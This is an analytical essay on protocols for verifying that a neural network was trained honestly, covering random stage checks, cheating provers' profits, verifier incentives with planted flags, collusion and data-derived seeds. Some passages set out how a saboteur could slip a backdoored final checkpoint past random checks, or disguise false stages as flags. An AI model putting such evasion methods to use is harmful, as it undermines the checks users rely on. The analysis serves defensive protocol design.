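A prover who cheats in a tenth of the stages has about a 1 in 200 chance of passing 50 checks. The simpler formula gives 0.5%, and it gives 44 checks for 99% detection, one more than necessary. It is much less accurate when the verifier must repeat a large part of the run. With ten dishonest stages, it gives 459 checks, but 368 are enough because each honest stage the verifier draws makes the next one more likely to be dishonest.

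The limit (1 − s)^α does not depend on T, so catching a given dishonest share takes roughly the same number of checks whether the run has 1,000 stages or 100,000. This makes the method attractive for long runs. For small shares, 99% detection takes at most about 4.6/s checks. But a fixed number of dishonest stages becomes harder to find as the run gets longer. Fifty checks find a single dishonest stage 5% of the time among 1,000 stages and 0.05% among 100,000.

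The prover cannot improve its chances by choosing where to cheat, because the verifier picks stages uniformly at random, so only the number of dishonest stages affects the chance of being caught. In the 2021 protocol, by contrast, a prover could hide false steps among the small updates that the verifier would ignore.

### What a single dishonest stage can do

A prover who only wants to save money has little reason to skip one stage out of 1,000, because doing so saves only a thousandth of the computation. But a prover who wants to corrupt the model could train honestly for 999 stages and then replace the final weights with a version that contains a backdoor. Only the last stage would be dishonest, so the run would pass 50 random checks 95% of the time. If the verifier always repeated the last stage, the saboteur could make the switch a little earlier and train the remaining stages properly.

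Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some trainers have such motives, and sketch a defence for future work. Honest updates should not be arbitrarily large, so a verifier could prioritise stages in which the weights moved unusually far. The verifier sees no weights until after the draw under the basic protocol, so the prover would also supply a compressed version of every checkpoint before it, made by projecting the weights onto a much shorter list of numbers.

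The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this compression useful. It shows that a random projection very probably preserves all the distances between n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε, as long as the shorter list has on the order of (log n)/ε² entries, however many weights the model has. The hash of the prover's original evidence would determine the projection's direction, so the prover would not know it during training and could not shape the updates to look small.

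This defence revives the old idea of checking the largest updates first, but uses it alongside the random draw. It could limit how far the weights move in one dishonest stage. Whether a saboteur can do serious harm within that limit depends on the model, and the distance between two sets of weights is at best a rough guide to how differently they behave.

### The attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested

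The experiments used a convolutional network on CIFAR images and a simpler network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each run had 1,000 stages of one epoch. Five verifiers checked each run, using the fuller version of the protocol, in which a dishonest stage has at least an even chance of being recognised when a verifier repeats it. Zhao and colleagues tried six types of attack:

| Attack | What the prover does | Runs that pass |
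|---|---|---|
| Known model | Submits a model trained beforehand | None |
| Model stealing | Submits a model that someone else trained for the same task | None |
| Stochastic spoofing | Submits random results in the correct format | None |
| Structurally correct spoofing | Changes the weights at random from stage to stage without training | None |
| Distillation-based spoofing | Alters some settings or the training process | None |
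| Partial spoofing | Trains some stages honestly and cheats in the rest | Depends on the honest share and on α |

The five rows of zeros confirm that the software works as intended, but they are weak evidence that the protocol would stop a determined opponent. According to Zhao and colleagues, these attacks invalidate the output of every stage, so a verifier who repeats even one stage will find a fault. The sampling formula gives the same result without an experiment, since a run with no honest stages cannot pass. Two of the attacks consist of random numbers, which no serious forger would submit.

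Zhao and colleagues classify the stronger forgeries from the earlier literature, by Zhang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, as distillation-based spoofing. Their table includes only that category, with no separate results for these attacks. They argue that their mechanism prevents the attacks because the attacks exploit a tolerance. The argument is sound as long as the comparison is exact, but it would need testing again on machines that round differently.

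The zero for model stealing also leaves the objection raised by Cao and colleagues unresolved, because the thief in the experiment submitted checkpoints that failed at every stage. If the thief had copied a complete run made with the same seed, every checkpoint would have reproduced, and only a seed tied to the prover's identity would have exposed the theft.

Partial spoofing is the only attack in the table that succeeded. It is also the most natural one for a dishonest prover, who can do most of the training, skip the rest and hope that the verifiers don't check the skipped stages. Zhao and colleagues report that the system detected almost all partial cheats when each verifier repeated 50 stages, or 5% of the run. With smaller samples, a prover who trained most of the stages honestly was more likely to be paid.

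## How many stages to check, and what it costs

A prover that skips 100 stages of a 1,000-stage run passes ten random checks about a third of the time. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how much the prover saves by cheating and how much it loses if it fails a check. Zhao and colleagues model the prover's profit to find how many checks make honest training the most profitable choice.

### The prover's profit

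Let M be the cost of training the whole run honestly and R the reward for an accepted run. The prover trains a share ρ of the stages honestly and skips the rest. The model assumes that all stages cost the same and that skipping one costs nothing, so the prover spends ρM. If a verifier catches the cheating, the prover gets no reward and pays a penalty of γR. There is no penalty when γ = 0, and when γ = 1 it is as large as the reward. Write Q(ρ) for the chance of passing. If nobody else is working on the task, the expected profit is

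u(ρ) = Q(ρ) · R − (1 − Q(ρ)) · γR − ρM

Suppose training costs $100, the reward is $200 and there is no penalty. An honest prover makes $100. A prover who skips a tenth of the stages spends $90 and, under ten checks, collects the $200 with probability 0.347. That is an average loss of about $21.

This example assumes that the verifier recognises every dishonest stage it repeats. If it recognises one only with probability κ, each stage it draws exposes the prover with probability κ(1 − ρ), and the chance of passing has the upper limit

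Q(ρ) ≤ (1 − κ(1 − ρ))^α

κ is 1 in the basic protocol but may be as low as 1/2 in the fuller version, where a prover can disguise a dishonest stage.

On a blockchain several provers may race for the same reward. P(ρ) is the probability that a prover who trains a share ρ finishes first. It starts at P(0) = 1 and falls as ρ rises, because honest work takes time. A prover stops as soon as a rival finishes, so it reaches point x of the work only with probability P(x). Its expected cost is therefore M times the area under P, and the full formula is

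u(ρ) = P(ρ) · [Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))] · R − M · ∫₀^ρ P(x) dx

Cheating in a race saves computation and makes the prover more likely to finish first. Zhao and colleagues measure the second effect with λ, an upper limit on the proportional rate at which P falls. If P(x) = e^(−λx) and λ = 3, an honest prover wins 5% of its races. It completes 32% of the work on average before it wins or gives up, so the reward must be more than 6.4 times M for honest training to be profitable.

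The protocol must make honest training profitable (u(1) > 0) and more profitable than any amount of cheating (u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1).

### How many checks are enough

Write β for M/R, the training cost as a share of the reward. Zhao and colleagues prove one theorem for a system without a penalty and one for a system with a penalty. Without a penalty, honest training is the most profitable choice if

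R > M · ∫₀¹ P(x) dx / (P(1) − (1 − κ)^α)

α ≥ max{ 2(λ + β)/(βκ), 2 ln(T/β)/κ }

The condition on R means that the reward must slightly exceed the level at which honest provers break even. With a penalty, the reward only has to exceed that level itself, and the number of checks no longer depends on T:

R > M · ∫₀¹ P(x) dx / P(1)

α > max{ β/(γκ), λ/κ }

The table gives the smallest whole numbers that satisfy these conditions for a run of 1,000 stages. The rows with strong competition use the race described above, with λ = 3.

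| Situation | Checks if κ = 1 | Checks if κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No competition, R = 2M, no penalty | 16 | 31 |
| No competition, R = 2M, penalty equal to R | 1 | 2 |
| Strong competition, R = 7M, no penalty | 44 | 88 |
| Strong competition, R = 7M, penalty equal to R | 4 | 7 |

A revised version of the protocol changes the payments to verifiers, but Zhao and colleagues prove the theorems about the prover under the same conditions on α, so these numbers still hold.

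The logarithm is needed to deter provers who do very little work. Without a penalty, a prover who fails the check loses only what it spent on computation. If it trained one stage out of T, that is M/T, so even a tiny chance of winning R is worth having. To make cheating unprofitable for anyone who trains between one stage and half of them, the proof keeps their chance of passing, which is at most e^(−κα/2), below β/T. This chance falls exponentially as α grows, so α has to grow only with the logarithm of T. With κ = 1 and no competition, going from 1,000 stages to a million raises α from 16 to 30.

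With a penalty, these provers expect a loss once their chance of passing drops below γ/(1 + γ), however long the run is. This threshold is one half when the penalty equals the reward. A prover who skips just one stage saves M/T and adds about κα/T to its chance of losing (1 + γ)R. Both amounts shrink in the same proportion as T grows, so the length of the run doesn't affect whether skipping one stage is profitable.

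The drawback of a penalty is that every prover has to deposit γR before starting, so that the system can collect it. Zhao and colleagues remark that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial, but nobody can deposit an infinite sum. They want γ to be low, ideally zero, so that people can take part without much capital.

### Whether one check can be enough

The theorems give numbers that suffice, and sometimes fewer checks will do. Take the case with no competition and no penalty, and let s = 1 − ρ be the share of stages the prover skips. The upper limit on its profit is then

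(1 − κs)^α · R − (1 − s) · M

As a function of s this is a straight line for α = 1 and a curve that sags in the middle for larger α, so its highest point is at one of the two ends. Honest training therefore wins whenever it beats training nothing at all, which means whenever

(1 − κ)^α < 1 − β

T does not appear in this condition. If κ = 1, one check is enough for any reward above M. If κ = 1/2, the number of checks depends on the profit margin. Two are enough when the reward is twice the cost, and four are enough when it is 11% above the cost.

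Zhao and colleagues report from their experiments, in which R = 2M, that honest training was the most profitable choice even when each verifier checked a single stage. At the guaranteed minimum of κ = 1/2, this is not quite true. The expected profit with α = 1 is

(1 − s/2) · 2M − (1 − s) · M = M

for every value of s. A prover who trains nothing earns as much on average as one who trains everything, so the prover has no financial reason to be honest. The reported advantage of honest training requires a verifier to recognise dishonest stages more than half of the time, or a second check.

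Two checks are still too few to deter a prover who has more tasks than hardware to train them on. Such a prover wants the highest profit per unit of computation, so cheating pays whenever Q(ρ) is greater than ρ. With two checks and κ = 1/2, a half-trained run passes 56% of the time. Two half-trained runs therefore take as much computation as one honest run but earn 12.5% more on average.

Removing this advantage in a run of 1,000 stages takes ten checks, even if the prover trains just one stage, because (1/2)¹⁰ is just under 1/1,000. This number also grows with the logarithm of T, so the extra checks in the no-penalty theorem are not just the result of a cautious proof. Under the model's assumptions, a completely invented run is still free to submit and has some chance of passing when κ is below 1. After 31 checks that chance is at most one in two billion, and a small fee for each submission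 would make the prover lose money on average.

### Computation, transfer and storage

Each verifier repeats α of the T stages, so the check takes this share of the original training:

α/T = αk/E

If α grows only with log T, the verifier repeats a smaller share of the training as runs get longer. In the 2021 protocol, the verifier repeated a fixed fraction of every epoch, so a longer run didn't lower the share.

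The prover posts T hashes and then sends up to two checkpoints for each drawn stage. In total it sends on the order of E/k + α|W| data, where |W| is the size of a checkpoint, or E + α|W| when the stage length is fixed. The hashes add little to this total, since 1,000 hashes of 32 bytes take up 32 kilobytes. Until the draw, the prover must also be able to produce any of the T checkpoints, and keeping them all takes T|W| of storage.

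Exact comparison can reduce both transfer and storage. The verifier can hash its own result for a stage and compare that with the published hash, so it needs only the starting checkpoint, which halves the transfer. To save storage, the prover can keep only every tenth checkpoint and recompute the others on request, because the designated seed makes the training repeatable. With 16 checks in a run of 1,000 stages, the prover would have to repeat about 7% of the training to recover the starting checkpoints.

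A shorter stage length k means less work for the verifier and more checkpoints for the prover. The table shows this for 1,000 epochs with R = 2M, κ = 1/2, no penalty and no competition, using the number of checks from the theorem.

| Epochs per stage (k) | Stages and checkpoints (T) | Checks (α) | Training repeated by each verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
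| 20 | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | More stages than the run has |

Storing 100 checkpoints instead of 1,000 gives the verifier seven times as much work and only reduces the transfer from 31 pairs of checkpoints to 22. Storage is usually cheaper than computation on graphics processors, so short stages are generally better for small models.

### What the experiments measured

In their MNIST and CIFAR experiments, Zhao and colleagues set the reward at twice the training cost, with no penalty and no competing provers. Each of the five verifiers checked between 1 and 50 stages. For races between provers, Zhao and colleagues rely on the theorems and leave experiments to future work.

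When five verifiers disagree about a run, Zhao and colleagues accept it if most approve, but pay the prover in proportion to the approvals, so three approvals earn three fifths of the reward. Full payment on a majority vote would make small frauds profitable. If a prover disguises one dishonest stage among 1,000, a verifier who checks 50 stages detects it with probability 1/40, and three of the five will detect it only about 0.015% of the time. With R = 2M, the prover would save 0.1% of M and lose an average of 0.03% of M. Proportional payment raises the average loss to 5% of M.

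With ten or more checks per verifier, the prover lost money unless it trained at least 90% of the stages honestly. For ten checks, the profit formula with κ = 1/2 gives a slightly lower break-even point of about 83%.

An honest run took 2,782 seconds, and each verifier took 171 seconds to check 50 stages, or 6.1% of the training time. This is more than the 5% expected from α/T because the fuller version of the protocol makes the verifier run about a fifth of the checked stages twice. Zhao and colleagues list their method's overhead as at most a tenth of the training, but that figure is for one verifier. The five verifiers together used 31% of the training time. With ten checks each, they would need about 6% in total.

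In the same timings, skipped stages still took some time, although the model assumes they take no time. A run without any honest stages took 169.5 seconds, about 6% of the time for an honest run, and a run with 90% honest stages took 95% of the full time. Cheating therefore saved less than the model assumes, at least for the kind of fraud timed. This error is safe for the verifier because it makes the theorems overstate the cheater's profit.

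For data transfer, Zhao and colleagues report these amounts:

| | MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| "Model size" | 52.41 MB | 162.60 MB |
| Data generated in training | 2,369 MB | 3,595 MB |
| Sent to each verifier, 10 checks | 147 MB (6.2%) | 382 MB (10.6%) |
| Sent to each verifier, 50 checks | 333 MB (14.0%) | 658 MB (18.3%) |

The data generated in training imply checkpoints of about 2.4 MB for MNIST and 3.6 MB for CIFAR, so the first row cannot be the size of the checkpoints. A thousand checkpoints of 52.41 MB would take up 52 GB, and sending two for each of ten stages would take about 1,000 MB instead of 147 MB.

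The row appears to give the sizes of the data sets. Krizhevsky, who helped compile CIFAR-10, lists its Python archive at 163 MB. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. At 28 × 28 pixels and one byte per pixel, these images and their labels take up 52.4 MB, if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes.

The transfer figures fit this explanation. Between 10 and 50 checks, each additional stage adds 4.7 MB for MNIST and 6.9 MB for CIFAR, close to two checkpoints of the smaller sizes. The remaining 100 MB for MNIST and 310 MB for CIFAR do not depend on the number of stages and were probably mostly training data. At ten checks, they made up more than two thirds of the transfer. The percentages in the table therefore don't apply well to large models, whose checkpoints make up nearly all of the transfer. Fifty pairs are 100 of the 1,000 checkpoints,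 or 10% of the data generated, whatever the size of the model.

### Larger models

In a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 32 bits each, the weights take up 28 GB. AdamW adds two running averages of the same size, which brings a checkpoint to 84 GB. A verifier who checks 50 stages receives two checkpoints for each, a total of 8.4 TB, which takes about 19 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Five verifiers would receive 42 TB, and a prover who keeps 1,000 checkpoints needs 84 TB of storage. The reward also has to cover these expenses, although M in the profit model includes only computation.

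The thesis *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (2026) objects to methods that repeat training from saved states because the computation they need grows with the size of the model and approaches that of the full training. Random checks repeat the same share of the training, α/T, for a small model and a large one, so their computation also grows with model size but does not approach that of the full training. Data transfer is the more serious problem, and Zhao and colleagues name communication for huge models as the main challenge for their approach.

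The choice of α matters more for data transfer than for computation. Sending only the starting checkpoints for 16 stages takes 1.3 TB, and a penalty that reduces the number of checks to two cuts this to 168 GB. A customer with a large model might therefore prefer to demand a deposit. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the weights off the blockchain, in a distributed file system or a cheaper secondary network, and using low-rank training, which works with compressed gradients. If it compresses only the gradients and their running averages, each checkpoint still contains 28 GB of weights to send.

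Large language models also require a different definition of a stage. Developers typically use most of the training text about once, so a run may be a single epoch, and the parties have to define a stage as a number of steps instead. A run of 500,000 steps could have 1,000 stages of 500 steps each. The theorems still apply, because they depend only on the number of stages and on every stage taking the same amount of compute.

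The seed would then fix the order of the whole data set in advance, and the verifier would look up the batches for steps 350,001 to 350,500 without going through the earlier ones. If the data is private, these short stages also reveal less of it. A verifier who repeats 50 of them needs only 5% of the examples, whereas repeating even one stage that lasts an epoch requires all of them.

### Provers with something else to gain

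Neither theorem covers the saboteur who corrupts a single stage out of 1,000 and, with κ = 1, passes 50 checks with probability 0.95. Suppose that such a prover gains an outside benefit B if the corrupted model passes. Leaving aside the small saving in computation, sabotage pays if

0.95 · B > 0.05 · (1 + γ)R

Without a penalty, a benefit of little more than 5% of the reward is enough to make cheating worthwhile. To deter somebody who stands to gain ten times the reward, γ would have to be at least 189, so every honest prover would have to deposit at least 189 times the reward. Shorter stages do not help, because the chance of drawing the one false stage is α/T, which is also the share of the training that the verifier repeats. Reducing the verifier's computation therefore weakens the protection against this attack.

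Majority voting makes the problem worse. With five verifiers, 50 checks each and κ = 1/2, a majority will reject a run with one disguised false stage only about 0.015% of the time. Proportional payment may cost the saboteur part of the reward, but the system still accepts the corrupted model. If one rejection were enough, the chance would be 12%. Zhao and colleagues decided against that rule because a single dishonest verifier could then block every run. As a compromise, one rejection could trigger a repeat of the stage that the verifier named, which would take little computation.

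Their answer to malicious provers is that the protocol still limits the number of stages such a prover can falsify. They prove that a run passes one verifier with probability at most ε if it has more than this many dishonest stages:

(2T/α) · ln(1/ε)

For 1,000 stages, 50 checks and ε = 1%, the limit on falsified stages is 184, or 18% of the run. A verifier who repeats a tenth of every run can keep the limit at 92 stages, however long the run is. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the result protects the model only if falsifying that many stages cannot do much damage.

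They would limit the damage from each stage by adding the search for unusually large weight changes described earlier, which they have not implemented or tested. The search would need a compressed copy of each checkpoint. Under a standard form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, roughly 6,000 numbers per checkpoint are enough to preserve the distances between 1,000 checkpoints to within 10%. Each compressed copy would take about 24 KB, compared with 84 GB for the full checkpoint of the large model.

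However, the prover supplies these compressed versions, and a verifier can confirm one only by obtaining the full checkpoint. A saboteur could invent a series of them that makes one large jump look like many small steps. Each invented version would be another false entry that the verifier might pick at random, so the defence might still raise the chance of detection, but nobody has measured by how much.

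## Giving the verifier a reason to check

Random checks deter cheating only if somebody carries them out. On a blockchain, the verifier is a stranger working for a fee, who can skip the work by approving every run without checking it. Stronger incentives for provers to be honest make this shortcut safer, because if no prover cheats, every approval is correct and a verifier who skipped the work earns the same fee as one who did it. But once verifiers stop checking, provers can cheat freely. Researchers call this problem the Verifier's Dilemma.

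### Why a verdict of success or failure is not enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that the dilemma persists under any payment scheme in which verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and honest checking costs them something. No such scheme has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the prover and verifiers are all honest. In such an equilibrium, each party settles on one course of action, and none can gain by changing alone.

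The proof assumes that everyone being honest is an equilibrium, then considers one verifier. An honest check of an honest run always ends in "success", so a verifier who reports "success" without checking submits the same report, receives the same payment, and saves the cost of the check. The verifier is therefore better off not checking, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem does not rule out a mixed equilibrium, in which the parties choose at random between honesty and dishonesty. If a full check costs $5 and catching a cheat pays an extra $100, a verifier breaks even on checking when 5% of runs are dishonest. A system that relies on this equilibrium needs ongoing fraud to give verifiers a reason to check.

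A larger bounty lowers the necessary amount of fraud but cannot remove it. Let v₊ be the most a verifier can earn by finding a cheat, v₀ its expected pay when a run passes, and ε the share of provers who cheat. With M as the cost of training and T as the number of stages, repeating one stage costs M/T. Checking even one stage loses money if

ε < M / (T(v₊ − v₀))

For a run that costs $100 and has 1,000 stages, repeating one stage costs ten cents. With a bounty $100 above the normal fee, a verifier should check nothing if fewer than one prover in 1,000 cheats.

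The protocol heavily penalizes a verifier whose accusation the prover refutes, so verifiers have less reason to reject honest runs. They are still tempted to approve runs too easily.

### Planting something to find

If verifiers check only when there are errors to find, the system can plant some. In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues simulated this for Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, by injecting invalid transactions.

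Zhao and colleagues put the planted items, which they call flags, inside every genuine training run because planting whole fake runs would work badly. A fake that contains mostly honest training takes nearly as much compute as a real run. If it contains hardly any, it takes little compute, but a verifier would recognise it after repeating a single stage and would have no reason to repeat the other 49.

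A flag cannot be a faulty stage, because every later stage would build on the fault. It is an honest stage that the prover trains with a different designated seed. From the main seed φ, the pseudorandom generator r produces three seeds for each stage t:

- r(3t) for a normal stage
- r(3t + 1) for a flag of type F₁
- r(3t + 2) for a flag of type F₂

The prover decides which stages to flag by secretly shuffling the numbers from 1 to T. If f is the share of stages to be flagged, a stage is flagged when its number is at most fT. Odd numbers put the stage in F₁ and even numbers put it in F₂. In a run of ten stages with f = 0.4, the list might be 7, 2, 9, 5, 1, 10, 4, 8, 3, 6. The numbers up to 4 fall on stages 2, 5, 7 and 9, so stages 5 and 9 are F₁ and stages 2 and 7 are F₂. At the end of training, the prover posts a hash of this list along with the hashes of the checkpoints.

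The verifier repeats each drawn stage with the normal seed. If the result does not match the committed weights, the verifier tries one of the two alternative seeds, chosen at random. The prover reveals the list only after the verifier has posted a label for every drawn stage, because a verifier who saw the list first could copy the answers. Anyone can then compare the labels with the list.

For very short runs, the hash alone does not hide the list. Ten stages can be ordered in only 3,628,800 ways, so a verifier could hash every order, find the match and claim the flags without training anything. A random salt in the hash, like the one Xia and colleagues use, would prevent this. With 1,000 stages, there are far too many orders to try.

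Flags also give up part of what the designated seed achieved, because an honest run now has one correct outcome for each choice of flags. Two honest provers will therefore usually end with different weights. Since the prover posts the list only after training, it could train a stage with all three seeds and keep the result it likes best. Zhao and colleagues point out that these deviations save no computation, which is enough to deter a prover who only wants money, but flags give a saboteur a little more freedom than before.

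### Why there are two kinds of flag

If there were only one kind of flag, a verifier whose first attempt to repeat a stage failed would write "flag" and move on. Cheating is rare, so this guess would nearly always be right, but any false stage that the prover had listed as a flag would pass. With two kinds, a guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong label amounts to accusing an honest prover, so the verifier does better to repeat the stage once more.

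It has no reason to repeat it a third time. If the stage is neither normal nor F₁, an honest prover must have used F₂, so the verifier reports F₂ without testing it. A dishonest prover can exploit this shortcut. A false stage matches none of the three seeds, and the result depends on the label in the prover's list and on the verifier's random choice:

| Label in the prover's list | Verifier tries F₁ and reports F₂ | Verifier tries F₂ and reports F₁ |
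|---|---|---|
| Normal | Caught | Caught |
| F₁ | Caught | Passes |
| F₂ | Passes | Caught |

This is the source of the catch probability κ = 1/2 in the earlier calculations. If the verifier draws three disguised stages, the prover escapes with probability 1/8.

A third attempt would catch every false stage and add little computation. In an honest run with 20% of stages flagged, about ten of the 50 drawn stages are flagged, and the first alternative seed fails for about five of those. The verifier would repeat 65 stages instead of 60, but nobody pays it for the extra five.

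The protocol should also limit how many stages a prover can disguise as flags. When f = 0.2, a true shuffle of 1,000 numbers marks exactly 200 stages as flags, so a prover who invents the whole run can disguise only those 200. It then passes a single check 10% of the time, well below the 50% that κ = 1/2 allows. However, Zhao and colleagues' printed procedure checks only the list's hash and its entries for the drawn stages, so a prover could commit to a list of small numbers that marks every stage as a flag. Verifiers can prevent this with almost no extra work by confirming that the list contains each number once.

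### Paying for each flag

The verifier receives R₁ for each flag it identifies and a much larger sum if it finds a dishonest stage. Zhao and colleagues prove that checking all α drawn stages pays best, provided that cheating is rare enough and that

R₁ ≥ (M/T) · (2/f + 1)

2α/T ≤ f < 1/2

The first condition follows from the value of one more check. Repeating a normal stage costs M/T and earns nothing, while identifying a flag costs 2M/T and earns R₁. If the next stage is a flag with probability p, the verifier's expected gain is

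p · (R₁ − M/T) − M/T

The second condition keeps p above f/2, because even if every stage checked so far was a flag, more than half of the run's flags remain unchecked. Putting p = f/2 into the formula gives the minimum for R₁. The upper limit on f makes normal stages the majority, so the verifier tries the normal seed first.

With 20% of the stages flagged, 2/f + 1 is 11, so a flag must be worth at least eleven times the cost of repeating a stage, or $1.10 in the $100 run. A verifier who checks 50 stages expects to find ten flags and earn $11. Repeating 60 stages at ten cents each costs $6, which leaves $5. A verifier who approves without looking cannot name the flags and earns nothing.

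The ten extra repetitions raise the work of checking from 5% of the training work to 6%. An invented run takes more work to check, because every stage fails with the normal seed and needs a second attempt. Zhao and colleagues found that checking such a run took 282 seconds, about 10% of the time needed for honest training.

The payments exceed the cost of the computation. At the minimum reward, five verifiers who each run 50 checks receive about $55 for a run that cost $100 to train, although their computation costs $30. If they each run ten checks, they receive $11. The conditions also rule out some long stages. In the earlier example with only 50 stages, the prover theorem gave 19 checks, and the conditions would then require at least 76% of the stages to be flags.

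Cao and colleagues, who criticise other parts of the protocol, also use capture-the-flag to pay for verification in their own blockchain design.

### Simulations with and without flags

Zhao and colleagues simulated five verifiers. Four were honest, and the fifth could choose how many of its 50 drawn stages to check. The expected reward was twice the cost of checking an honest run. They varied the share of honest runs from 0 to 100% in 20-point steps. Dishonest provers trained 90% of their stages properly.

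Without flags, the verifiers' pay depended only on agreeing with the majority. When all the runs were honest, the simulated verifier earned most by checking nothing, as the theorem predicts. With flags, it earned most by checking all 50 stages whenever at least 40% of the runs were honest.

When fewer runs were honest, the verifier did better to stop after 20 to 30 stages. A correct rejection paid a fixed amount regardless of flags, and that many checks were usually enough to earn it. If one tenth of a run's stages are false, the formula used earlier gives 25 checks about a 72% chance of exposing the run when the prover has disguised all the false stages, and a 93% chance when it has disguised none. Zhao and colleagues think this much cheating is unlikely because provers have good reason to be honest. But flags work best when fraud is already rare, so verifiers in a system recovering from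 a wave of fraud would check less than they should.

### Five verifiers and one vote

Paying the prover in full whenever a majority of verifiers accept its work makes small frauds profitable, not just the single false stage in the earlier example. If each of five verifiers has a small probability q of finding a fraud, the probability that at least three find it is only about 10q³, while the prover's saving grows in proportion to the number of stages it skips.

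The table shows this for 1,000 stages, ten checks per verifier and a reward of twice the training cost. The prover disguises every skipped stage as a flag and pays no penalty. All amounts are shares of the training cost.

| Stages skipped | Computation saved | Average loss, full pay by majority | Average loss, proportional pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Under 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 10% |
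| 20 | 2% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 30 | 3% | 4.4% | 28% |

With full pay, a prover can profit from skipping 20 stages. Proportional pay removes this advantage because each verifier controls one fifth of the reward, whatever the others decide. The prover's expected pay is then the same as with a single verifier, so the theorems for one verifier also apply here. Zhao and colleagues also describe a stricter version that pays proportionally when the majority approves and nothing when it rejects.

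In the experiments, verifiers are still paid for agreeing with the majority, which is a problem when few of them find a false stage. Suppose there is one disguised false stage among 1,000 and each of the five verifiers checks 50. A verifier who finds it is in the majority only if at least two of the other four find it too, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Otherwise the system accepts the run and pays the verifier who found the false stage nothing.

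### When prover and verifier cooperate

Zhao and colleagues model the verifiers as independent, and a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one party changing its behaviour alone, so their proof does not protect against a prover and a verifier who collude. The flags even give the prover something to offer, because a verifier who privately receives the prover's list can name every flag without repeating any stage. In the $100 run, that verifier would save $6 of computation and still collect its $11.

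This deal does no direct harm to the model if the prover is honest, but a dishonest prover can offer the same list, and the verifier's labels will match it. If three of the five verifiers accept, the system approves an invented run. If the reward is $200, the dishonest prover receives three fifths, or $120, without training anything, while an honest prover makes $100 after costs. The two honest verifiers receive nothing because they voted with the minority.

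With two accomplices, the majority rejects the run, but the simple proportional rule still pays the prover $80. The stricter rule pays nothing, which is a good reason to prefer it. Choosing the verifiers at random after the prover has posted its hashes would make accomplices harder to arrange, but the prover could still offer the list to whoever is chosen.

Later penalties might deter such deals. Zhao and colleagues allow future users to recheck a result and have dishonest verifiers punished. The designated seed lets anyone with the data and the revealed list train from the specified starting weights and compare each hash, even if nobody kept the checkpoints. An entirely invented run would fail at the first stage. But if the prover trained the first half honestly and invented the rest, the auditor would have to repeat half of the training to prove the fraud, and somebody would have to pay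 for that.

### Other ways to keep verifiers working

Flags are one of several answers to the dilemma. Optimistic verification accepts a result unless somebody disputes it. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that such systems settle a dispute by dividing the computation into small steps and searching for the first one on which the parties disagree. The blockchain then repeats only that step, since both sides accept everything before it.

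*opML* (2024), by Conway, So and colleagues, applies this approach to machine learning and adds an "attention challenge" to keep validators, its name for verifiers, from skipping checks. The submitter first publishes a hash that conceals the result. Each validator then hashes its own address together with the result it has computed. If this hash falls below a set threshold, the validator must respond or face a penalty, and only someone who has done the computation can tell whether a response is due.

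The opML paper proves that validators will then always check and submitters will never cheat if the penalty multiplied by the chance of a challenge exceeds the cost of checking. Zhao and colleagues still count opML among the schemes that need some cheating to keep verifiers active. Their criticism does not seem to fit the attention challenge, whose penalty applies whether or not anybody cheats. Their impossibility theorem does not exclude it either, because the required response conveys more than "success" or "fail". For training, the greater drawback is that each validator must pay to repeat the entire computation. If a run costs $100 and the chance of a challenge is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1,000.

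In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) check only a random sample of results and claim that the only equilibrium is a pure-strategy one in which everyone is honest. Zhao and colleagues dispute this claim too, and object that when checks are unlikely, the scheme requires large deposits and catches few cheats.

Peer prediction pays people for honest reports by comparing their reports with those of others, so it needs neither planted flags nor a known correct answer. *It Takes Two* (2024), by Zhao, Chen and Zhou, proposes it as a solution to the Verifier's Dilemma. Zhao and colleagues leave its use in their training protocol to future work. It might replace the protocol's majority rule, which doesn't reward a lone verifier for finding a real fraud.

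## Other sources for the seed: the training data and each new block

Zhao and colleagues can take the seed from the previous block because somebody posts the task before the work starts. A regulator who wants to check a privately developed model has no task posted in advance. The developer chooses the data and when to train, and may not hear from the regulator until the model is finished. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol for this case, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the training data determine the seed. In SEDULity, a blockchain design that Cao and colleagues published in December 2025, the prover derives a new seed for every stage from the block it is trying to add to the chain.

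### A seed computed from the data

In Proof-of-Training-Data, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript: the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then checks whether the model came from those data. A developer that trained on forbidden data might look for an innocent data set that seems to lead to the same weights. It could start the fake run close to the finished weights, or construct training examples whose gradients push the weights where it wants them.

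To prevent both, Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the examples d₁ to dₐ and a 32-bit number r that the prover chooses:

s = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₐ), r)

Public generators turn s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order are held out as validation data, so the prover cannot select those either.

To construct an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches it. But changing even one bit of the example changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of the training data, so the forger's calculation no longer applies. An example that had the same effect on any weights would still work, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make one.

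Developers often train several times on the same data with different seeds, and r lets them do this. It allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and trying one takes little work because the prover can hash the data once and change only r. A prover might use this to place certain examples late in training, when the model has less time to forget them. Putting seven chosen examples into the last of 18 stages takes about 18⁷, or 612 million, attempts, so several values of r will probably work, but for eight examples, probably no value will.

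The 32-bit limit is less strict than it looks. The formula takes the examples in the order the data set lists them, so rearranging the list or adding a space to one document also produces a new seed. Searching through seeds still cannot get near a chosen point among millions of weights, because each new seed gives an unrelated random result.

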